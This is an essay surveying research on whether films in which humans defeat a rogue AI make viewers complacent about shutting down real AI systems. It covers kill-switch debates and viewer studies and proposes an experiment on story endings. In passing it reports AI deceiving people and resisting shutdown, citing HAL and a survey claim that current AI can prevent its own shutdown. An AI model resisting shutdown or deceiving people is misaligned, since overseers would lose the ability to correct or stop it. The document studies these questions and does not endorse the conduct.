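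skluug is right about the script. But Javorsky is also talking about what comes into people's minds, and a metal skeleton with glowing red eyes looks malevolent whatever its motives are. Both can be correct, because the picture on the poster and the plot of the film teach different things.

Some researchers expect an AI disaster to be less cinematic. A Vox article predicted that it would be creepier than *The Terminator*. This was partly based on a misunderstanding of Paul Christiano's warning that AI systems might seek "influence", which the article interpreted as influence over people's minds. Christiano replied that he had meant influence over resources in general, and that controlling the military was a central example. skluug counts this in favor of comparing AI risk to *The Terminator*.

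The dispute is mostly about why the machine attacks. skluug mentions the outcome only briefly, conceding that the films show a broadly fair fight and suggesting that there would be no movie if people didn't stand a chance. If real systems were far more capable than Skynet, the danger would be "worse than Terminator". So although "AI risk is like *Terminator*" fairly summarizes how a conflict might start, it is a poor guide to how people might survive.

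The Future of Life Institute has tried to replace the image with more hopeful stories. It runs a worldbuilding competition and helps run a contest for television scripts. The imagined worlds include one where AI distributes goods fairly and another where it has moved heavy industry off the planet. These stories may ease fear, but they are unlikely to teach much about control because the AI in them already does what people want. The institute is also preparing scenario maps with decision points for writers, which could help more. The slower ending of *AI 2027*, in which a committee stops using a suspect system, shows that a story can be about such a decision.

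### Susan Sontag and the inadequate response

Susan Sontag made the best-known criticism of last-minute rescues in "The Imagination of Disaster" (1965), an essay about the science-fiction films of the 1950s. Visualising Peace's *The Imagination of Disaster* (2022) notes that these films seem to draw on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Slate (2013) quotes Sontag's view that they relieve boredom through dangerous situations with "last-minute happy endings". She also thought they make the unbearable seem normal, "thereby inuring us to it".

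PopMatters' *The Imagination of Disaster 2.0* summarises her complaint that the films raise valid concerns but have formulaic endings and don't address the political systems that brought the world so close to destruction. The same criticism applies to victory endings about AI. The heroes can stop Ultron and never ask why two scientists were able to build it without telling the rest of their team, and a viewer who enjoyed the rescue may feel that the matter is closed.

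Sontag called the imagery of disaster the emblem of an "inadequate response". The Other Journal also quotes her as declining to blame the films for this. She thought they reflected how poorly most people were coping with the nuclear threat. She was therefore not arguing that the films made a better-informed public complacent. Films and audiences may both be complacent without either having made the other so.

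Her description fits some later films badly. McKibbin (2012), in *Science Fiction*, remarks that the genre began to address social and political themes almost as soon as her essay appeared. *Colossus: The Forbin Project* is about governments that hand their weapons to a machine, and *WarGames* is mostly about how a sensible-sounding military decision nearly ends the world. Her claim that such films inure people is also a critic's interpretation, and it conflicts with the claim that HAL made people more afraid of computers.

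### "We'll always have something to stop them"

The belief that a rogue AI would be easy to stop does exist in public life. On 15 April 2026, Fox Business broadcast an interview in which Maria Bartiromo asked President Donald Trump about reports that officials had called an emergency meeting with major banks over an Anthropic model. According to Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026), she asked together whether government should have some safeguards and whether there should be a kill switch for some AI agents. Trump replied, "There should be," and went straight on to America's lead over China. Reuters' *Trump backs government AI safeguards in banking system, acknowledges risks* (2026) treats the reply as support for both. Trump didn't explain who would build the switch or what it would stop.

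He was more confident in September, when Bev Turner of the British channel GB News asked whether people had the guardrails to deal with machines that turn against humanity. He replied that it would be fine: "We'll always have something to stop them, right? We'll have a little gear" (Roll Call, *Bev Turner of GB News Interviews Donald Trump*, 2026).

The two answers sound alike but have different consequences. "We should build a way to stop it" is a call for work, and someone who thinks no reliable switch exists yet can agree with it. "We can always stop it" is a prediction that gives anyone who believes it little reason to fund a switch, though it could come true only if other people built one anyway. The AI Kill Switch Act, whose introduction in July Nusca (2026) reported for *Fortune*, fits the call for work because it would require developers to maintain the means of shutdown.

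The Future of Life Institute welcomed Trump's April answer the next day. In *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), the institute's head, Anthony Aguirre, calls Trump "exactly right" and explains what a robust off-switch would take. He says software is not enough for highly superhuman AI, which he thinks nobody should build, so people would need to build controls into the hardware beforehand. He argues that this is feasible because AI chips already have security features like those that let people shut down an iPhone remotely, and the institute has built prototypes.

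Aguirre may well be right that the parts exist. But his statement gives no test results, and a phone doesn't try to get around its own lock. Axios reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. His reply therefore supports the case for building a switch, but not the assumption that one will always be there.

On 14 September, Dario Amodei had just called for slower development, independent evaluation and international cooperation. Trump posted that day that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Black Enterprise's *Trump Condemns Warnings From AI Experts As A ‘Sick Conspiracy’* (2026). This is a very clear statement of the idea that the right person matters more than institutions. On the same day, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct under which people must be able to correct or shut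 down AI systems. That rule would at least require somebody to build the means of doing so.

There is no evidence that films caused any of these views. Trump doesn't mention a film in either answer about stopping AI. In September he compared AI with television and radio, which people had also expected to do more damage than they did, and while discussing jobs he said that computers are "created by us". This confidence could come from ordinary life, where nearly every machine has an off switch that works. Many Americans have presumably seen many of the same films and reached a different view. *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the president rejecting voters' turn against AI and data centres.

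## What studies of viewers have found

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies how an AI story ends and then measures what viewers believe about controlling real AI. Researchers have mostly asked people how much science fiction they watch, or shown them a film, and then measured their attitudes to robots or AI. The results are only indirect evidence about the effect of endings in which humans win, and many of them could have been the same if humans had lost in every film.

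### What people remember

For *Envisioning AI futures* (2026), Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest aged 19 to 23, half of them in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. They excluded science and engineering students and anyone working in IT. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student expected.

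The students found failure much easier to imagine. Many named *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, and about a third used a title as shorthand, assuming the interviewer would understand. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked it. Of the eight who said it had not influenced them, seven referred to it anyway. One student felt influenced by *The Terminator* without having seen it.

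Their bad futures were about uprisings, machine dictatorships and people with nothing left to do. One student described everything in flames, a civil war against robots, and then oppression, with people living in smaller civilisations. This is roughly the plot of a film in which humans defeat the machines, but without the victory at the end. It's weak evidence that viewers forget the rescue, because the interviewers had asked for a very negative future, and a rescue would not have fitted that request.

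Most of the students' good futures were short and vague, and they often resembled the present with better household gadgets. Vicsek and Pinter report that students who did borrow from films used idealistic scenes from before the conflict starts. The researchers don't mention anyone borrowing from an ending. That makes sense, because a victory ending usually removes the machine, so it can't show what living well with AI would be like.

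Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019. One American wrote that in science fiction AI "ALWAYS ends badly", although people survive most of the threatened catastrophes in Boyd's tally. The respondent may have remembered the rebellion but forgotten who won, as people who remember HAL as a warning seem to do, though a single comment is weak evidence.

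At the time, 40 per cent of respondents said they learned about AI from films or television shows, nearly as many as from television reports (42 per cent) or social media (45 per cent). Only 13 per cent mentioned using products that contain AI. These figures have probably changed since then. Vicsek and Pinter's second group of students, who had used ChatGPT and similar tools, relied less on films and more on their own experience. Some thought the new tools made the films look more plausible, and others less plausible.

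### Whether viewers believe what they see

Most of the students in Budapest thought the films exaggerate something real. Only six called science fiction entirely unrealistic, and only two highly realistic. They generally considered a very bad future only partly feasible and placed it 100 to 200 years away.

This could make viewers complacent however the film ends. A person who expects the danger in 150 years has no more reason to pay for a kill switch now than someone who expects the heroes to win. Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because they resemble film plots. AI safety advocates make the same complaint about *The Terminator*. A few students had become more positive about AI because they found the films so unfairly negative.

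The researchers interviewed 60 students in one city and don't claim that the proportions hold for anyone else. The interviews covered the students' associations, their imagined futures and how plausible they found science fiction, but not how they thought the stories end.

For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues surveyed a much larger sample of 1,222 Americans in spring 2020, with quotas to match the census for age, education and gender. People who thought entertainment depicts AI realistically were more likely to see AI as a possible emotional partner or an apocalyptic robot than to imagine it taking jobs or carrying out surveillance.

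The survey can't establish that trusting the films leads people to expect robots like those in the films, because people answered both questions at the same time. Someone who already fears a robot apocalypse has a good reason to call *Terminator 2* realistic. The question about realism also covers the whole depiction, so the answers would not show whether a viewer found Skynet's rebellion believable but its defeat silly.

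Before the survey, the researchers held focus groups with students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin. Participants watched clips from *Terminator 2*, *2001*, *Age of Ultron* and other works, and discussed whether apocalyptic scenarios justified worrying about AI. Clips are a sensible way to start a discussion, but responses to them can't show how a complete story affects viewers.

Nader and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that fiction is especially likely to change people's beliefs when it is their main or only source on a subject, and that viewers who are more absorbed in a story adopt more of its beliefs. Fiction could therefore mislead viewers about shutting down an AI, since few have any direct experience of it. However, *Popular culture and genetics; friend, foe or something more complex?* describes a growing body of research in which people use fiction selectively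 and critically. In one study, students of human genetics "found facts in fictions and fictions in facts".

### A whole film, and two weeks later

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned students to watch one of two complete science-fiction films from 2012 that most people hadn't heard of. In *Robot & Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia becomes friends with his service robot. The comparison film, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, is about journalists who interview a man building a time machine, and has no robots. The analysis covered 56 people, 41 of them women, with an average age of 21.

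The students who had watched *Robot & Frank* felt they had a much clearer idea of what humanlike service robots are for. They scored one point higher on a five-point scale, a difference of more than one standard deviation. The gap was still 0.97 points an average of 16 days later.

However, the scale measured how clear the students' idea felt to them. It included statements such as "I could name several chores in which service robots could support elderly people", and the film had just shown them a robot doing chores for an elderly man. Nobody checked whether the idea was accurate. A film in which the heroes blow up the AI's core might also give viewers a clearer idea of how to stop an AI, even though that idea would be wrong.

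The film had no detectable overall effect on whether students would want to use such a robot. The difference was 0.16 points on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.25, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7. The researchers did find an indirect effect, in which the film gave students a clearer idea of the robot, those with a clearer idea felt that it suited them better, and those who felt this were more willing to use one. Only the first link was tested by random assignment. The other two are correlations, which may arise simply because people who like robots give higher ratings on everything. Appel and colleagues also suggest that a clearer idea of a technology can put some people off it.

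In *Robot & Frank*, the robot urges Frank to erase its memory because its recordings could be used to convict him. The film does not end with anything like a victory over a machine. If the students learned anything about control from it, it was that a good machine will ask to be reset. The researchers acknowledge that a film presenting technology as the dangerous product of human arrogance might have a more negative effect.

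Their review of earlier work describes several experiments that bear more closely on background assumptions. People read stories containing true and false statements about the world, then took a quiz, and they used statements from the stories in their answers, including false ones. Rapp and colleagues put such statements into stories with fantastical settings and found that readers still used them, but less than when the setting was ordinary. A science-fiction setting therefore seems to offer partial protection against false ideas. Viewers could absorb the idea that a networked AI has a single core in this way, because films mention it in passing while the audience is thinking about whether the hero will survive.

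### Frequent viewers

Political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction affects opinions about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Opponents call these weapons "killer robots", and supporters complain that the name exploits people's memories of films. Their survey experiment, published in 2018, used a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, according to Young and Carpenter's summary for Good Authority. They asked participants which popular films and series on a list they had seen. Half answered before the questions about weapons, so that the films were fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards.

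Neither the order of the questions nor the phrase "killer robots" had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Thinking about the films first increased this opposition among the most avid viewers. Few participants mentioned science fiction when they explained their fears in their own words.

This is some evidence against the idea that victory endings make people complacent. If they did, the people who had seen the most victories should have been the least worried, and reminding them of the films should have relaxed them. The opposite happened, at least for weapons. But a result that appears only in a subgroup is more likely to be due to chance than one for the whole sample, and worried people may choose to watch more science fiction. A viewer could also oppose killer robots and still believe that a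 determined hero would beat them.

People who watch more are sometimes more enthusiastic about technology. In February 2024, researchers surveyed 1,015 American adults about two technologies that don't exist: uploading a human mind to a computer, and making other planets habitable. They scored viewing, interest in science news and the perceived likelihood of each technology from 0 to 3, and support for each from 0 to 4. The table shows how much support and perceived likelihood differed with each extra point of viewing or of interest in science news, after adjusting for age, income, politics and other factors.

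| Outcome | Science-fiction viewing | Interest in science news |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support for mind uploading | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Support for making planets habitable | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Belief that people will develop mind uploading | not significant | 0.29 |
| Belief that people will make planets habitable | 0.08 | 0.29 |

On these figures, someone who watches science fiction nearly every day scores about 0.9 points higher in support for mind uploading than someone who rarely watches it. Following science news closely is associated with a bigger difference on every question. Part of the link with viewing came from people who feel mentally and emotionally immersed in the stories. The researchers say they can't tell which way the influence runs, since people who like the idea of living on Mars may seek out films about it.

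Earlier surveys had found similar links between watching science fiction and supporting therapeutic cloning, gene editing, robotic space probes and AI itself. One explanation is that a film shows people a working version of the technology, which can excite them even if the plot is frightening. The usual example is *The Lawnmower Man*, a 1992 horror film that generated enthusiasm for virtual reality. A rogue AI film might likewise make powerful AI look more achievable and more interesting, however it ends. An ending in which humans win could add to this effect by letting the audience enjoy the machine without leaving afraid, but nobody has tested that.

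Obozintsev's University of Delaware thesis came slightly closer to testing it. Participants saw AI described as social progress, a Pandora's box, or both. The descriptions had little effect on their opinions, but Obozintsev concludes that a positive account that also addresses people's fears may be particularly good at producing positive feelings. A victory ending does roughly the same thing by raising a danger and then reassuring people, though the experiment used descriptions of a technology, not stories.

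### Do people expect to keep control?

Recent American surveys ask more often what people want or fear than what they expect. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reported that voters of both parties think developers should build the most powerful AI only if people can shut it down and keep it under control. The institute campaigns for AI safety, and its wording may have encouraged agreement. Voters could also agree with the condition whether they think reliable shutdown is impossible or take it for granted.

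Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey hosted by the Future of Life Institute, covered 2,000 American adults in late September and early October 2025. Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI that mentioned its possible benefits and its critics' warnings of extreme risks. Two thirds then said that AI becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 23 per cent called it a bad reason. These answers are judgements about how bad the outcome would be.

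The survey also tested what people know about current AI. Just under half correctly judged that it can deceive people, and fewer still knew that it can act to prevent its own shutdown. Machines in popular films have resisted shutdown since HAL did in 1968, so viewers evidently don't assume that real AI can do whatever film AI can. This counts against the simplest version of the worry about victory endings, because viewers who don't make that assumption may also not expect to be rescued from real AI as people are in films.

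Of the people who scored high on the knowledge test, 77 per cent called loss of control a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 52 per cent of the low scorers. Some of this difference comes from the test itself, because a person who assumes the worst about AI would get the questions about deception and shutdown right without knowing much about it.

Only one poll directly covers whether people can keep control of AI, and it is the least reliable of the polls. In California Insider's *Survey Reveals Growing Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*, 69 per cent of respondents disagreed that people will be able to keep control of increasingly advanced AI, 20 per cent were unsure or neutral, and about 11 per cent agreed. The respondents seem to have been the outlet's own readers, who chose to take part, and people who worry about AI are probably more likely to answer a poll about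 it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* reports that voters who have to choose lean towards worrying more about economic disruption than about AI falling out of human control.

These results don't suggest that films have reassured the public, but the pollsters did not compare viewers with non-viewers, so people might be even more pessimistic without the films. The pollsters also asked about losing control of AI, not about whether people could stop it afterward. A viewer influenced by films in which humans win could expect people to lose control of AI and still expect somebody to stop it in time. To detect that belief, pollsters would have to ask something like "If an advanced AI escaped from its developer, how likely is it that people could stop it before it did permanent harm?"

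### Stories about other disasters

*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments on another kind of fiction, dystopian stories. The stories consistently made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violent action. Contrary to the conventional view, they did not reduce people's trust in politics or their sense that they could influence it.

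Viewers might learn from victory endings that everything will be fine, or that a few brave people matter more than institutions. The result is closer to the second lesson. A viewer who learns from a film that rebels fix what governments break could become less interested in rules for AI without becoming any less afraid of it. However, the experiments were about politics, and they tested dystopian stories as a genre rather than comparing endings.

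*The Day After* (1983), a television film about a nuclear war, ends without a rescue, so it seems a natural comparison for films in which somebody stops the missiles. Feldman and Sigelman studied its political impact in 1985. Researchers can measure the effect of the whole film by comparing viewers before and after the broadcast, or viewers with non-viewers. They can't isolate the effect of the ending this way, because every viewer saw the same one. For that, they would need to show another audience a version in which the missiles never launch.

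People who design health warnings also have to decide whether a frightening message needs to offer a way out. A film that ends in victory offers one only to its characters, since viewers can't dive to a sunken submarine or chase a villain between biplanes. A warning about smoking can give viewers a helpline number, and an AI film might do something similar by showing a character who reports a fault and gets a dangerous system withdrawn. Findings about warnings that tell people what to do therefore probably don't apply to films in which a hero does something viewers can't.

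### Size, duration and direction

The measured effect of watching a single film or being reminded of films ranges from large to undetectable, depending on the outcome. In Appel's experiment, one film had a large effect on how well people felt they understood a robot, but no detectable effect on what they would do with one. Young and Carpenter's reminder about films had no effect in the sample as a whole. Frequent and infrequent viewers can differ by almost a point on a five-point scale, but some of that difference is probably because people choose films that suit the views they already have.

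When a small study finds no detectable effect, that is weak evidence that there is none. A common rule of thumb is that researchers need about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations. Appel and colleagues had about 28 people in each group, so they could reliably detect only differences of about three quarters of a standard deviation or more. Their experiment would usually have missed an effect half that size, which would matter a great deal if a film reached tens of millions of people.

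The only evidence on how long the effect lasts is a single follow-up about 16 days later, when the students' impression had hardly faded. That is encouraging for teaching with films, but slightly worrying if films mislead. The follow-up doesn't show what happens after a year, or after thirty films with similar plots.

Whether frequent viewers are more favourable or more opposed to a technology seems to depend on the technology more than on the genre. They are more opposed to autonomous weapons and more favourable to gene editing and mind uploading. A film presumably makes a technology more vivid, and people then react to it partly according to what it would do to them. No study has measured whether AI films make people more or less confident of stopping a rogue AI.

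### An experiment on endings

Researchers could settle much of this by making several versions of one film that differ only in the last act and randomly assigning people to watch one.

| Version | Last act | What it helps to measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Victory | The AI takes over, and the heroes shut it down at the last moment | The usual ending |
| Defeat | The same plan fails, and nobody can try again | The effect of the rescue, by comparison with the victory version |
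| Early stop | Staff act on a small warning sign and withdraw the system before it can take over | Whether prevention can teach as well as rescue |
| Unrelated film | A story without AI | What people believe without any of the endings |

The unrelated film is essential for telling which version changed viewers' estimates. Suppose people put the chance of stopping an escaped AI at 50 per cent after the victory version and at 40 per cent after the defeat version. If people who watched the unrelated film say 40 per cent, the victory made its audience more confident. If they say 50, the victory changed nothing and the defeat made its audience less confident.

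The researchers should also ask participants whether they would support spending money on inspections, how many places a person would have to reach to switch off an AI, and how early people would notice that it was dangerous. A victory could make people more confident without reducing their support for prevention. The worry about complacency would then be wrong, even though the ending had changed what people believed. To detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, the study would need about 400 people in each group, or 1,600 in all. Three of the 65 people in Appel's study dropped out before the follow-up, so the researchers should recruit about 1,700. A follow-up after several months would be more useful than one after two weeks.

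A cheaper version would use a story that already has two endings, such as *AI 2027*. Researchers could give each reader one ending at random to compare the effects of human defeat and prevention. To test a last-minute rescue as well, a writer would have to add a third ending.

People may give one answer in a questionnaire and do something else in an emergency, so measuring beliefs is not enough. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, argue that scientists should put people in controlled simulations of technologies that don't exist yet and record how they behave. In their best-known work of this sort, they collected over 40 million decisions worldwide about how driverless cars should behave in unavoidable accidents. Researchers could use this method by having participants run an imaginary company after the film. The company's AI system would show small,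 ambiguous signs of trouble, and participants would lose points each time they stopped it unnecessarily. If people who had seen the version in which humans win waited longer to stop the system, they would be acting on the lesson that danger is obvious or that there is always time to recover.

Rahwan and colleagues admit that such simulations have a serious weakness, because the results cannot yet be compared with a real situation, and people today may not respond as people who live with the technology would. Participants would also know that losing the game would have no real consequences for them.

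It is harder to find people whom the films have not already influenced. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19 per cent of respondents had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*, and the student in Budapest felt influenced without having seen one. The experiment would therefore measure the effect of one more ending on people who already know many. Even if it found no effect, the endings they already knew could have shaped their beliefs.
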